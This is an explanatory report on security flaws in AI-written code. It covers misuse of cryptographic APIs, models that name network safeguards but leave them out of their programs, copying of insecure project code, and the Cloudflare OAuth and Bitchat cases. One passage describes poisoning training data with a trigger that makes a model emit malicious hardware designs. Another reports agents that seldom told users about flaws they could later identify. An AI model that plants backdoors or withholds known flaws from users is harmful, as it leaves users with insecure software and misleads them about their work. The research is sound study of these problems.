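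The result is about whether the programs compile, and four programs are too few to show whether the questions made the code more or less secure. The questions did not guarantee security, since the program with the repeated nonce was one of the four. The prompt had asked how to generate nonces securely just before the model wrote that program. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) reports a similar gap in software for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, where models could name security checks that their programs lacked.

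The low compilation rate is probably weak evidence about current coding tools. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they had one attempt at each program. A coding agent can read the compiler's error messages and try again, but the compiler would not report a repeated nonce.

### Java interfaces from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

The record for Java is longer because two research teams used the same tasks almost three years apart. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then the newest model in ChatGPT, in September 2023. Its 48 tasks covered five application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of ready-made functions that a program can call. The five APIs handle cryptography, secure connections, Google logins, fingerprint authentication, and checks on whether a device or app has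 been tampered with.

GPT-4 answered each task 30 times. Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 were valid programs, and 946 of those used the interface the task required. The researchers used CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java, to search the cryptography and connection programs for misuse. CryptoGuard had found only 49% of the mistakes in an earlier benchmark, so they also reviewed its results by hand. They judged the other programs entirely by hand. Around 70% of the programs contained at least one misuse, and for 23 tasks every program did.

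GPT-4 picked the correct interface in nearly 99% of its valid cryptography programs, but misused it in about 62%. The misuse rate ranged from about 3% for generating random numbers to 100% for basic encryption and for storing keys. Many encryption programs used the insecure ECB mode. ECB is the default in Java, and that default caused much of the misuse that Egele and colleagues had found in Android apps.

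Mousavi and colleagues point out that human programmers had a similar record. Earlier research on more than 2,000 open-source Java projects found misuse in 64% of the places where the code used Java's cryptography interface. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to misuse the interface from such code. The two rates could also be similar by coincidence, because the 62% is a share of short programs written for set tasks and the 64% is a share of individual uses in complete projects.

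*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the 36 tasks on cryptography and secure connections, using the same criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misused an interface in 373 of 1,019 valid programs, or 36.6%. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, did so in 569 of 973, or 58.5%. In 2023, GPT-4's rates were about 62% for cryptography and 85% for secure connections, so GPT-5.5 was a substantial improvement.

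The two experiments were not identical. Lu and colleagues added instructions about the program's format and switched off GPT-5.5's extended reasoning, which may have made its results worse than ordinary users would get. One person chose the misuse labels after comparing a manual review with CryptoGuard's findings, and nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have agreed. Still, an improvement this large on the same tasks strongly suggests that AI cryptographic coding has made some progress.

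Asking for security also helped more in the Java review than in CIPHER. A short instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points. Llama's rate fell by 5.2 points, though this result was less stable and may be due to chance. CIPHER's secure wording lowered the combined rate by only 2.5 points compared with its neutral wording. Part of the difference is probably because the Java review covered only 13 types of misuse, fewer than CIPHER, so a program had fewer ways to fail.

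The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 short descriptions of known mistakes, with advice on avoiding each one, and found no misuse in any of 1,016 valid programs. The descriptions came from the same catalogue as the criteria for judging the programs, so the model had received advice on the mistakes that the reviewer would look for. The result therefore doesn't show whether the programs contained mistakes outside the catalogue. It agrees with CIPHER's finding that models tend to avoid weaknesses named in the prompt.

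### Choosing an algorithm and using it safely

Veracode's 87% pass rate for cryptography reflects only the choice of algorithm, though it looks far better than any of these results except the Rust study's low rate of critical misuse. A program with a modern cipher would pass even if its key were written into the code and its nonce never changed. Secure use also depends on where the key comes from, whether each nonce is new, whether the recipient checks for tampering and what happens when that check fails.

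A sound algorithm can also be wrong for its purpose. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that models often used SHA-256 where a function such as PBKDF2 would have been stronger. SHA-256 is a secure hash function, but it is designed to be fast, which lets someone who has stolen password hashes test guesses quickly. PBKDF2 slows this down by repeating its calculation many times. A check against a list of broken algorithms would not flag SHA-256.

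A model that makes each decision fairly reliably can still write unreliable programs. If a program required five independent decisions and a model made each one correctly 87% of the time, only about half of its programs would be free of mistakes. The gap between the two kinds of result therefore does not by itself prove that models lack a separate skill of combining parts. A single decision can also be difficult on its own. The small models in the four-language study by Lu and colleagues got a single decision wrong in 36% to 54% of programs.

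In the Java tests by Lu and colleagues, mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks, which suggests they were not independent, since independent mistakes would have been spread more evenly. Llama's valid programs contained no misuse in digital signatures or in asymmetric encryption, which uses separate keys for encrypting and decrypting. However, all of its valid programs for deriving a key from a password or validating certificates contained misuse. GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in signatures, asymmetric encryption or random numbers, but had substantial problems with deriving keys, storing them and opening secure connections.

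The tasks that went badly tend to require several decisions that the request does not cover. A program that derives a key from a password, for instance, needs an unpredictable salt, enough repetitions and a safe source for the password. A program that connects securely to a server must check that the certificate is valid and belongs to the right server, but the connection will appear to work without either check.

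The test conditions may have contributed to some of these failures. Lu and colleagues asked for a complete program with a main function for testing it, and the easiest way to supply the password such a program needs is to write an example into the code. A developer might replace that password before using the program, but the reviewer had to count it as a misuse. The test conditions cannot explain missing certificate checks or weak salts, which a developer would have no obvious reason to revisit once the program worked.

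## Why a model omits a safeguard it can describe

A model may leave out a safeguard because it does not know about it, but often there is another reason. *When Talk Isn't Code* compares what 15 models could describe about network security with what they put into their programs. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi-3 and several older and smaller ones. All ran in the same coding agent, Claude Code, so differences between agents could not affect the results.

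The study used four kinds of network software. A DNS resolver finds the numerical address for a name such as example.com. A reassembly gateway rebuilds messages that the network has split into fragments. An HTTP forwarder passes web requests from one computer to another, and a firewall allows or blocks traffic. Standards and research papers had already documented the attacks on all four.

The researchers asked the models to list the security checks that a resolver or a gateway needs. They also had each model act as the software in a conversation, replying to one network message at a time. Finally, they had it write the software in Python and attacked the finished program. They used the same 51 test cases for the conversations and the programs. Of these, 26 were attacks on a particular safeguard, 20 tested ordinary functions and five concerned instructions hidden in network data.

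An automatic checker looked for the attacker's data in the output to determine whether each attack had worked. To make sure every attack tested only one safeguard, the researchers wrote secure programs and switched off one safeguard at a time. Each attack had to fail against the complete program and succeed once the safeguard it targeted was off.

### A DNS check missing from every program

A resolver sends a question to the server responsible for a name and waits for the reply. An attacker who cannot see the question can still send a forged reply. If the resolver accepts the forgery, it may store a false address and direct its users to the attacker's computer.

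A defence called 0x20 encoding makes DNS replies harder to forge. The resolver writes the name in a random mix of capital and small letters, such as eXamPLe.cOm, and accepts a reply only if it repeats that mix. DNS servers ignore capitalisation in lookups, so the genuine server can still answer. A name with n letters has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so an attacker forging a reply for example.com has to guess the right one out of 1,024. Resolvers have used this defence since 2008.

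The researchers asked each model three times which checks a resolver needs, without naming any. Of the 14 models that managed to write a resolver, all except MiniMax-2.5 mentioned at least once that it should check whether a reply keeps the capitalisation of the name in the query. Each of the 14 then wrote three resolvers, using a functional specification, a security specification and a set of public tests. All 42 programs lacked the check. They converted the name in the reply to lower case before comparing it with the original. This is a sensible way to compare DNS names, but it discards the capitalisation on which the defence depends.

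### Naming a check and writing it

The researchers made the same comparison for five checks, three for DNS and two for reassembly. This gave 68 model-check pairs. They counted a check as missing if an attack on it succeeded against at least one of the model's programs.

| | Check present in the programs (42 pairs) | Check missing (26 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Model named the check in most of its answers | 42 | 22 |
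| Model applied the check in every conversation | 41 | 10 |

The models named the check in 64 of the 68 pairs, so naming it barely helped predict whether the program would include it. The programs included the check in 62% of all pairs and in 66% of the pairs where the model had named it. A model's behavior in conversation was a better predictor, since 80% of the checks it applied there were also in its programs.

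These figures cover only five checks, and the letter-case check accounts for 14 of the 26 omissions. The researchers matched answers by keyword and gave credit generously. The answers may also overstate what the models could recall while writing code, because listing safeguards on request is easier.

Models sometimes did worse in conversation than the programs they wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing the resolver, accepted a reply with the wrong identification number even though it had just written down the right one. Its program handled the same attack correctly because the code looked up the number for every reply. Across the DNS attacks, conversations flagged 14 of the 17 cases where a model's programs were vulnerable and raised four false alarms in 98 safe cases. Such a test could be a useful first filter, but it would miss about one real vulnerability in six.

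Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested security knowledge more broadly in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. They asked four models 6,382 questions about established rules for secure coding, and average scores ranged from 86% to 97%. The share of programming tasks for which the models wrote working, secure code was lower than these scores by 47.9 percentage points for short functions and 72.9 for web applications.

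Those gaps exaggerate how much knowledge goes unused, because answering a question is easier than building an application. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, produced a working web application in 12.8% of attempts, so most of its failures came before security was an issue. Access to tools also affects performance. With the same knowledge, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote working and secure functions for 60.5% of the short tasks on its own and for 91.6% when it could use files and run commands. But the agents in *When Talk Isn't Code* omitted the letter-case check even though they had such tools.

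Across ten models, Patir and colleagues found that those with higher scores on the knowledge questions tended to write more secure working functions, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Such a correlation may help to tell strong models from weak ones, but it cannot show whether a particular program contains a particular check.

Models also seem better at recognising a flaw than at avoiding it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed their own code and detected 70 of 89 flaws. Asking a model about a safeguard before it writes the code may help less. In the Rust tests by Elsayed and colleagues, a model reused a nonce just after it was asked about generating nonces safely.

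### Gaps in the specification and limits of ability

A model that can describe a check may still omit it because it doesn't treat the check as part of the task. In most of the tests in *When Talk Isn't Code*, a written security specification solved this problem. The table gives the attack success rate for the median model.

| Software | Conversation, no specification | Conversation, full specification | Program, full specification |
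|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 30% | 13% | 15% |
| Reassembly gateway | 37% | 4% | 0% |
| HTTP forwarder | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Firewall | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the firewall conversations, attacks on the median model still succeeded 50% of the time when it had only the functional specification. When the models also had the security specification, every model blocked every attack. A functional specification describes what a firewall must do with legitimate traffic, and a model cannot reliably infer from it what the firewall must refuse.

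The effect on programs is harder to measure, because the agents that wrote them always received an extra note about the protocol. For reassembly, HTTP and firewalls, this note listed the security properties the software needed, so median attack success on these three was at most 2% even without the security specification. For DNS, the note contained only an instruction to match replies by identification number and source address.

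The DNS security specification did not mention the letter-case check, and the other documents contained only a one-line remark about it. The models might have omitted the check because nobody required it, or because they could not implement it. To find out which, the researchers added one paragraph to the specification requiring the resolver to randomise the case of the letters in each question and to reject any reply that did not match exactly. In one further experiment they added an example of an existing rule, and in another they deleted rules.

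| Change to the specification | Attack | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the letter-case rule | Wrong letter case | 42 of 42 | 13 of 38 |
| | Excessive storage time (control) | 10 of 41 | 9 of 38 |
| Added an example of an existing DNS rule | Reply about an unrelated domain | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Deleted the rule on overlapping fragments | Overlapping fragments | 0 of 84 | 4 of 76 |
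| | Too small a first fragment | 3 of 42 | 6 of 39 |
| | All nine reassembly attacks | 9 of 378 | 21 of 349 |
| Deleted the rule on the first fragment | Too small a first fragment | 3 of 42 | 6 of 39 |
| | Overlapping fragments | 0 of 84 | 2 of 78 |
| | All nine reassembly attacks | 9 of 378 | 18 of 351 |

The added paragraph cut the success rate of the letter-case attack from 100% to 34%. The success rate of the control attack, which targeted a different check, stayed at 24%, so the new programs had not become more secure in general. This is strong evidence that the gap in the specification caused most of the omissions.

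Some models had trouble even with the new paragraph. Five blocked the attack in all three of their programs, but Kimi-2.6 and MiniMax-2.5 failed every time. Those two and MiniMax-3 accounted for eight of the 13 remaining failures. DeepSeek-Pro-4 had written resolvers under the original specification but ran out of time on all three attempts under the new one.

#### A rule that models had and did not always follow

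The control attack involves the time to live (TTL) of a DNS answer, which is how long a resolver may store the answer. A resolver should cap this time so that a false answer cannot stay in storage for long. The specification required a cap, and 14 of the 15 models applied it in conversation, but seven models wrote at least one program that stored the TTL unchanged.

A gap in the specification cannot explain this omission. Lack of ability is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the seven models wrote at least one program that resisted the attack. These models had read the rule, but evidently applied it in some attempts and left it out in others. The missing cap and the missing letter-case check together accounted for 84% of successful attacks on DNS programs, including programs from settings with less help.

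#### Adding an example and deleting a rule

The specification already stated in general terms that a DNS server may give answers only about its own part of the naming system. The researchers added a worked example of this rule and had four Claude models write new resolvers, but the number of successful attacks did not change. They think the remaining failures reflect a limit on the models' ability to carry out a rule that involves several records at once.

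Twelve programs are too few to support that conclusion. Ten of them had blocked the attack before the example was added, so the models could usually follow the rule. Even if the example had eliminated both failures, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The experiment can rule out a dramatic effect in these four models, but a smaller, useful effect remains possible.

More surprisingly, removing one reassembly rule also seemed to weaken the programs against other attacks, and the overall attack success rate rose from about 2% to 5% or 6%. The researchers have no explanation for this. They treat it only as an observation, because the differences are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

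Most programs still had the check whose rule the researchers had deleted from the specification, so models don't omit every safeguard that a specification leaves out. For instance, only 4 of 76 attacks with overlapping fragments succeeded. However, the agents' separate note on reassembly listed the required security properties, so deleting a rule from the specification may not have hidden it completely.

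#### What happens when a request names the rule

People who build applications by describing them to an agent rarely write a security specification. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) distinguishes security rules that nobody mentioned from insecure instructions that an agent followed. An experienced developer may take the unmentioned rules for granted, while the user assumes the agent will handle them. The study found few insecure instructions, but it could count only those that remained in the project's files or comments.

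Including a security rule in the prompt does not always produce a better program. When Patir and colleagues added the relevant secure-coding rules to their prompts, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 percentage points. But fewer programs worked, so the share that were both working and secure fell by 1.1 points. In a related test, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had to criticise and improve its own encryption code. It replaced AES-CBC with AES-GCM, which also detects tampering, but the task required CBC, so the other software could no longer decrypt the messages.

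A general rule can also lead a model to write the wrong check. In one task, a program had to reject line breaks in a value it placed in a web response, because an attacker could use them to insert extra content. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra security training checked only whether the value was properly encoded text. Line breaks are, so they passed. The added DNS paragraph may have worked better because it described exactly what the resolver had to send and what it had to compare.

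Models sometimes omit a safeguard even when given precise instructions to include it. The models in *Broken by Default* wrote C programs that calculated how much memory to request without checking whether the result was too large for the computer to represent. Telling them to guard against this had no measurable effect.

### Programs that pass every test

Functional tests can make an omission harder to notice. Kimi-2.6 wrote three reassembly programs with access to the public tests but not the security specification. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments by position and joined them. They had no code for overlapping fragments, although the agent's note listed the rule about them.

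An IPv6 standard requires the receiver to drop a whole message if its fragments overlap, because different computers may rebuild such a message differently. The public tests checked that the program rebuilt valid messages but never required it to reject a message. When given the full security specification, Kimi-2.6 added an explicit check for overlaps, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

Tests may even make security worse, though the evidence is slight. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's HTTP programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% when it had them. The researchers suggest that the agent introduced a new weakness while changing its code to pass. But each setting had only 12 attacks, four on each of three programs, so the increase is from three successes to five and could easily be due to chance. Every program also passed the public tests the first time the researchers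 ran them, so the agent must have made any such changes earlier, while running the tests itself.

The tests helped with ordinary faults. MiniMax-2.5's DNS resolvers failed all 24 functional checks without the tests, because of a single coding error, and passed all 24 with them. The tests did not address the missing safeguards, though a developer who saw this improvement might reasonably trust the new programs more.

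The missing TTL cap shows how a test can reward the wrong behaviour. The public tests checked that a stored answer expired when its TTL ran out, and a program that copies every TTL unchanged passes that check. A similar problem could arise in training if a model is rewarded only for passing functional tests.

### Flaws copied from the user's own material

Models may also repeat flaws in code that users give them. In an early study, *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) took 100 discussions about Java encryption from the programming forum Stack Overflow, each containing at least one security mistake. They gave the questions to ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and asked for answers with example code. Only three answers were free of the mistakes on the researchers' list.

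Asking ChatGPT for a "secure" solution increased the number of answers counted as secure to 42 out of 100. When asked about the exact lines that still contained mistakes, it corrected another 26. Most of the remaining 32 used CBC encryption, which the researchers always counted as a risk because it does not detect tampering by itself.

ChatGPT could often describe the safeguard it had left out. One answer kept a fixed salt from the original question. When the researchers asked about that line, ChatGPT explained that each user should have a random salt and supplied code to create one. Telling it to make sure every line was secure did not have the same effect, so a user would have had to know where the mistake was to get it fixed.

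The experiment could not show that ChatGPT had copied the mistakes, because it did not include corrected versions of the same questions. GPT-3.5 might have made many of the same mistakes anyway. Its training data may also have included these public discussions.

*SoK* (2025), a survey, compared how vulnerable and repaired example code affect newer models. It used 200 short functions with known vulnerabilities, each of which also had a repaired version. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were shown one version or the other and asked to write new code. They produced vulnerable code about as often in both cases, with no significant difference.

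The study may have missed a modest effect. It apparently used a language model to look for the vulnerabilities, and a separate experiment in the same survey found the six models unreliable at that task. It also gave each model one short function, whereas a coding agent can search a whole project for examples to follow.

In paired C and C++ tasks, Sun and colleagues found that insecure examples elsewhere in the project lowered the share of attempts that compiled and resisted the attack by an average of 35.4 percentage points. This is good causal evidence of copying, since the two versions of each task were otherwise the same. It is not an estimate for ordinary projects, because the researchers chose tasks with similar code nearby.

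The effect was much smaller in another experiment, where the agents did not need the existing code. Three agents wrote new web applications in a folder that already contained unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications whose weaknesses could not occur in the new one made little consistent difference. The agents therefore seem to have copied particular patterns rather than written worse code in general.

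When the researchers told the agents to be careful with existing code, or reminded them to follow good security practice, the gap in the C and C++ tasks narrowed, but 11 to 32 points remained, depending on the model and the instruction. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents, including GPT-6 Astra, whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, the agents identified the relevant one in 69.9% of cases. When asked in separate conversations why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed a similar piece of code that was also vulnerable. A model's account of its own choices may be inaccurate, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

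Three of the five models never volunteered a warning about the flaw in their final message to the user, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 11.8% of cases. Asking the agents about bugs may also have prompted some of the recognition. The researchers asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so the result does not show how often they would have reported nonexistent flaws in secure code.

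The agents in that study worked from written documents and had no existing resolver to imitate, so copying from a project cannot explain the missing DNS check.

### Insecure examples in training data

Models learn to program largely from public code, much of which is insecure. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a Veracode executive argues this is the root of the problem. That code includes WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable application for teaching security. The article also attributes the poor results for Java to its age, since programmers were using it before SQL injection was widely understood. This is plausible, but the article offers no experiment to support it.

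One of Veracode's own figures suggests that training data is not the whole explanation. A GPT-5 model without extended reasoning scored 52% on Veracode's test, well below the GPT-5 models with extended reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, but all of these models probably learned from much the same public code.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. Ten connect vulnerable training examples with insecure output, but the evidence is mostly indirect. One paper found that a code collection contained 19,944 outdated files with known vulnerabilities that later versions had fixed. Models could have learned from these files, but the finding does not link any of them to a flaw in a model's output. Another paper found that GitHub Copilot reproduced vulnerable versions of code more often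 than repaired ones.

Deliberate sabotage provides clearer evidence that a model can learn insecure patterns from its training data. In one experiment, researchers added malicious hardware designs and a trigger to the training data, and the model reproduced the malicious design when the trigger appeared. The result is weak evidence of how often models learn ordinary mistakes that nobody planted.

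The most direct test of whether insecure training code causes these flaws would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes it. He et al. note that few studies isolate a single property of the data in this way. They describe one such experiment on correctness, in which removing code that failed to compile from the training data led to more correct programs. Outside researchers usually cannot trace a commercial model's flaws to their source because companies keep their training data secret.

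In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the direct test for security on a small scale. They started with 113,811 Python functions and removed the 6,965 that a static analyser flagged. They then trained one copy of CodeT5, a small and old model, on the full set and another on the filtered set, and compared the two copies' answers to five requests.

Only the request for a database query showed a difference between the two models. The model trained on the full set inserted the user's text directly into the query, while the one trained on the filtered set used placeholders, which prevent SQL injection. Both answers needed corrections before they would run. For three other requests, neither model wrote anything coherent enough to judge, and for the last, both wrote secure code. Xia and Alalfi call this "weak but supporting evidence". Both models also started from a version of CodeT5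 that had already been trained on code without the filter.

Extra training can make a model's code less secure even when the new data contains no code, and so no insecure examples to copy. The 2025 survey *SoK* reports that training on ordinary online comments increased the rate of vulnerabilities in two models' code by 16%, and that training on toxic comments increased it by 34%. The programs worked as well as before. Both figures are relative increases in flaws reported by automatic tools, and those flaws may not be exploitable.

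Models may omit safeguards because they were trained on ordinary insecure code, a reasonable hypothesis with little direct evidence so far. *Broken by Default* offers this explanation for the missing memory checks, since public C code usually lacks them too, and the failure of explicit instructions is consistent with a habit learned in training. Public resolver code may likewise have taught the models writing DNS programs to ignore letter case, but if so, that habit was easy to override. After the researchers added one paragraph to the specification, 25 of 38 programs blocked the attack.

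## Protocols and login systems drafted with AI: public cases

Tests on set tasks leave out the experienced engineers who might direct an AI model and check its work. Two releases from 2025 suggest what can happen with real software. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, published a login library that an AI model had largely written and its own engineers had reviewed. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, published Bitchat, a messaging app that began as a weekend project with an AI coding assistant. Both lacked a basic check that specialists already knew was necessary.

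### Cloudflare's OAuth library

OAuth is a standard that lets one application use a person's account on another service without learning the password. A calendar app might use it to read the invitations in someone's email. The email service runs an OAuth server, which asks the user for permission and then gives the app a token, a string of characters that the app sends with each later request. Cloudflare's library provides most of an OAuth server for programs on Workers, the company's hosting platform, but developers write the permission page themselves.

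In the description that accompanies the code, Cloudflare (2025) credits Anthropic's model Claude with writing most of it. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Workers, was sceptical at first and expected to laugh at the results, but the quality of the code shocked him. He rejected the label "vibe coded", which usually means that someone accepted AI-written code without examining it. He wrote that "every line was thoroughly reviewed and cross-referenced with relevant RFCs" by security experts who already knew those RFCs. The description still contained this assurance in March 2026.

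#### The return address

Before an app can use an OAuth server, it registers one or more return addresses (redirect URIs). When a user wants to connect the app, the app sends the user's browser to the server with a request that includes the app's identity and a return address. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser to that address with a short-lived code, which the app then exchanges for a token.

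The server therefore has to check that the return address in the request is on the app's registered list, or it may send the code to a stranger. It must check when the request arrives and again when someone exchanges the code. Cloudflare's library checked only at the exchange, after the server had sent the code. According to *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), OSV's copy of Cloudflare's security advisory, an attacker might be able to steal a user's credentials and impersonate that user. The flaw is listed in the public register of product vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-4143.

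An attack could work only if the user had already approved an app on the same server and then visited a malicious website. The server also had to approve repeat requests from a familiar app without asking again. The library leaves automatic approval up to developers, many of whom allow it. Cloudflare rated the flaw 6.0 out of 10, or medium. NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, the US government's record, repeats that score without adding its own assessment. Cloudflare fixed the flaw in version 0.0.5 of the library. In its current developer guide, Cloudflare also requires the permission page to show where the tokens will go, which gives users a chance to notice an unfamiliar address.

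The advisory describes the problem as a "well-known, basic mistake, covered extensively in the RFC and elsewhere". The library's author had known about the requirement and thought about it a lot during the design, but "then, somehow, forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code". The author overlooked the same kind of gap that appeared in the network software tests of *When Talk Isn't Code*, where models described safeguards that their programs lacked.

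#### A protection that attackers could skip

A separate flaw, CVE-2025-4144, affected PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the short-lived code. The app creates a new secret for each login and normally sends the server a hash of it at the start. To exchange the code later, the app must present the secret itself, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. The library included this check, but OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025) reports that an attacker could make the server skip it.

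PKCE was an optional extension in OAuth 2.0, but it is required in the draft of OAuth 2.1, which Cloudflare's library implements. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, requires OAuth 2.1. A server with the flaw therefore violated both standards, even though its code contained the protection.

Neither flaw affects logins by a legitimate app, which uses its registered return address and sends its secret, so a test that logs in and checks for a token would pass. Miggo, a security company, notes that the fix for the return address came with a new test that submits an unregistered address and checks that the server rejects it. Such a test would have exposed the flaw before release.

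Cloudflare scored the severity of the PKCE flaw at 5.3 (medium), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025) scores it at 9.8 (critical). The two scores use different versions of the same rating system, and GitLab's also assumes that an attacker could do maximum damage without any action by a user. Cloudflare's score seems more accurate, even though the company had an interest in a low score for its own product. PKCE is an extra layer of defence, so an attacker who gets past it still has to obtain an authorization code.

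#### What the engineers caught and what they missed

Cloudflare published the library's commit history, a record of each saved change, and many of the prompts behind those changes. Neil Madden, who wrote *API Security in Action* and once worked as security architect for an OAuth vendor, examined the code and its history in June 2025. He stressed that he had taken only a brief look.

The code's structure impressed Madden at first, but he considered the tests far too thin for a login system. They covered basic functions, whereas he would expect at least one test for every MUST and MUST NOT in the standard. He also found that the code for generating tokens made some values more likely than others, a classic mistake that Claude had made in the first version. Madden did not think anyone could exploit it, because the tokens were still too hard to guess. But he took it as a sign that experts had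 not really reviewed every line, or had trusted Claude too much. On the first day, one developer had saved 21 changes directly to the main version with no visible review.

That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because engineers can review code later without leaving a trace in its history. The history shows that at least one of them read Claude's work closely. The library encrypts certain user data so that only someone with a valid token can read it. At one point Claude protected the encryption key with a value that the database stored beside it, so anyone who obtained the database could have decrypted the data. The engineer called this "beautiful code with one big flaw" and explained to Claude how to fix it.

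Claude also stored an unprotected "backup" of the encryption key. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter quoted the prompt in which the engineer asked whether this backup defeated the encryption. The commenter doubted that a non-expert would understand the question, let alone spot the problem.

The engineers made questionable decisions of their own. They chose settings that let scripts on almost any website read the library's responses, although Madden thought the usual dangers probably did not apply. They also apparently asked Claude how to support apps that cannot store a secret securely, and accepted its suggestion of a method that OAuth 2.1 had dropped.

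| Problem | Origin | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value could unlock the encryption key | Claude | An engineer noticed during development |
| Unprotected backup of the encryption key | Claude | An engineer noticed during development |
| Slightly predictable tokens | Claude | Madden noticed after release |
| Website scripts could read responses too freely | Engineers | Madden noticed after release |
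| Return address not checked in time | Unclear | Advisory after release |
| PKCE check could be skipped | Unclear | Advisory after release |

Ory, which makes competing login software, published a harsher critique by its founder, *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*. The founder objects that a key used in protecting the stored data is written into the library's public code. Madden found the key harmless because it serves as a fixed salt and the protection comes from the random token.

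The two views differ less than they seem to. Ory's founder concedes that an attacker would also need someone's token, but he wants a secret on the server as a second barrier. Cloudflare claims only that a leak of the database alone would not reveal the encrypted data, and that remains true despite the fixed key.

Ory also recommends replacing SHA-256 with PBKDF2 for storing the apps' own secrets. That is sound advice for passwords, which people often choose badly, but nobody can guess a long random secret, whichever function is used. Cloudflare's engineer made the same point when Claude tried to use PBKDF2 with 100,000 repetitions on a random token. A reviewer or a model can raise a false alarm by applying a documented rule to a situation it wasn't meant for.

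#### The defence of the method

Varda (2025) said building the library with AI took a few days, and estimated that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or perhaps months. He called the project "a pretty ideal use case" because the standard and the platform were well known and the interface was clear. When he tried using AI on the core of Workers, it generally did not save him much time.

One critic pointed out that the commits ran from late February to 20 March and then tailed off. Varda, the library's author, posting as kentonv, replied that he had done a lot of work on about five of those days, alongside his main job. In the Hacker News discussion, he put the library at about 5,000 lines, including tests and documentation, and guessed that writing it by hand would have taken two to five times as long.

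These are personal estimates of the time needed to build the library, and they do not establish how much work it took to make it secure. A clear, well-known standard gave Claude plenty to work from, but the library still broke that standard's rule about return addresses.

Madden thought the library was "not bad" as a first version but would not recommend using it yet. He also doubted that an average human programmer would have done better. His former employer, ForgeRock, had found hundreds of security bugs in its own OAuth software despite expert reviews and hundreds of thousands of automated tests.

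### Bitchat

Bitchat sends encrypted messages between phones over Bluetooth, without a central server. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, released it on 6 July 2025. *Jack Dorsey says his ‘secure’ new Bitchat app has not been tested* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that Dorsey promised "secure" and "private" messaging.

Alex Radocea, a security researcher, showed that an attacker could impersonate a user's trusted contact in the messaging app Bitchat, because its identity system did not reliably connect the contact with that person's encryption keys. If an attacker can pass off their own key as a friend's, the app will encrypt the message correctly, but the attacker will be able to read it.

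In *Building secure messaging is hard*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits confirms the finding and calls the app's problems "fundamental design flaws". Correct code and a stronger cipher would not have solved them, because the design did not establish who was at the other end. The problem was well known, and apps such as Signal already let two people compare a code to confirm that they have each other's real keys.

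Bitchat also had weaker forward secrecy than the best messaging apps. Forward secrecy limits how many messages someone can read after stealing a key. Bitchat kept the same keys for a whole session instead of changing them with every message, as is standard. Trail of Bits considers this a concern only for users with unusual security needs, so it was much less serious than the identity problem.

#### How serious was Dorsey about security?

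Trail of Bits agrees that nobody should have relied on Bitchat for sensitive messages, but argues that critics were wrong to infer that Dorsey did not care about security. He had published all the code and a description of the protocol, so outsiders could review them. He patched a different flaw, a buffer overflow, in less than four hours. The app's page warned users that nobody had independently reviewed its security.

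The warning deserves less credit than Trail of Bits gives it, because Futurism reports that Dorsey added it only after the launch. Trail of Bits also criticises him for promptly discussing the app's use at protests in Kenya, even though, according to the warning, the app was unsuitable for that sort of situation.

At least one journalist took Bitchat's security features at face value. Trail of Bits quotes a TechRepublic journalist who wrote that these features set the app apart from WhatsApp, Telegram and others. Bitchat was about a week old, while WhatsApp had gone through years of audits and real-world use. The impressive features hid a basic flaw from this journalist, but one article can't show how often people make the same mistake.

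On 15 July, Dorsey announced that Bitchat had moved to Noise, an established framework for setting up encrypted connections. This was a substantial improvement, because Noise offers ready-made ways for each side to prove that it holds a particular long-term key. Users still need to find out whose key it is, and Trail of Bits points out that most Signal users rarely compare codes to check this. Google and Meta, among others, address the problem with public records of users' keys, but such records normally need a central operator, which Bitchat was designed to avoid.

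#### How much of it did AI write?

Gizmodo reports that Dorsey built Bitchat with Goose, Block's AI coding assistant. In the introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, the host also says that Dorsey used Goose for the first version.

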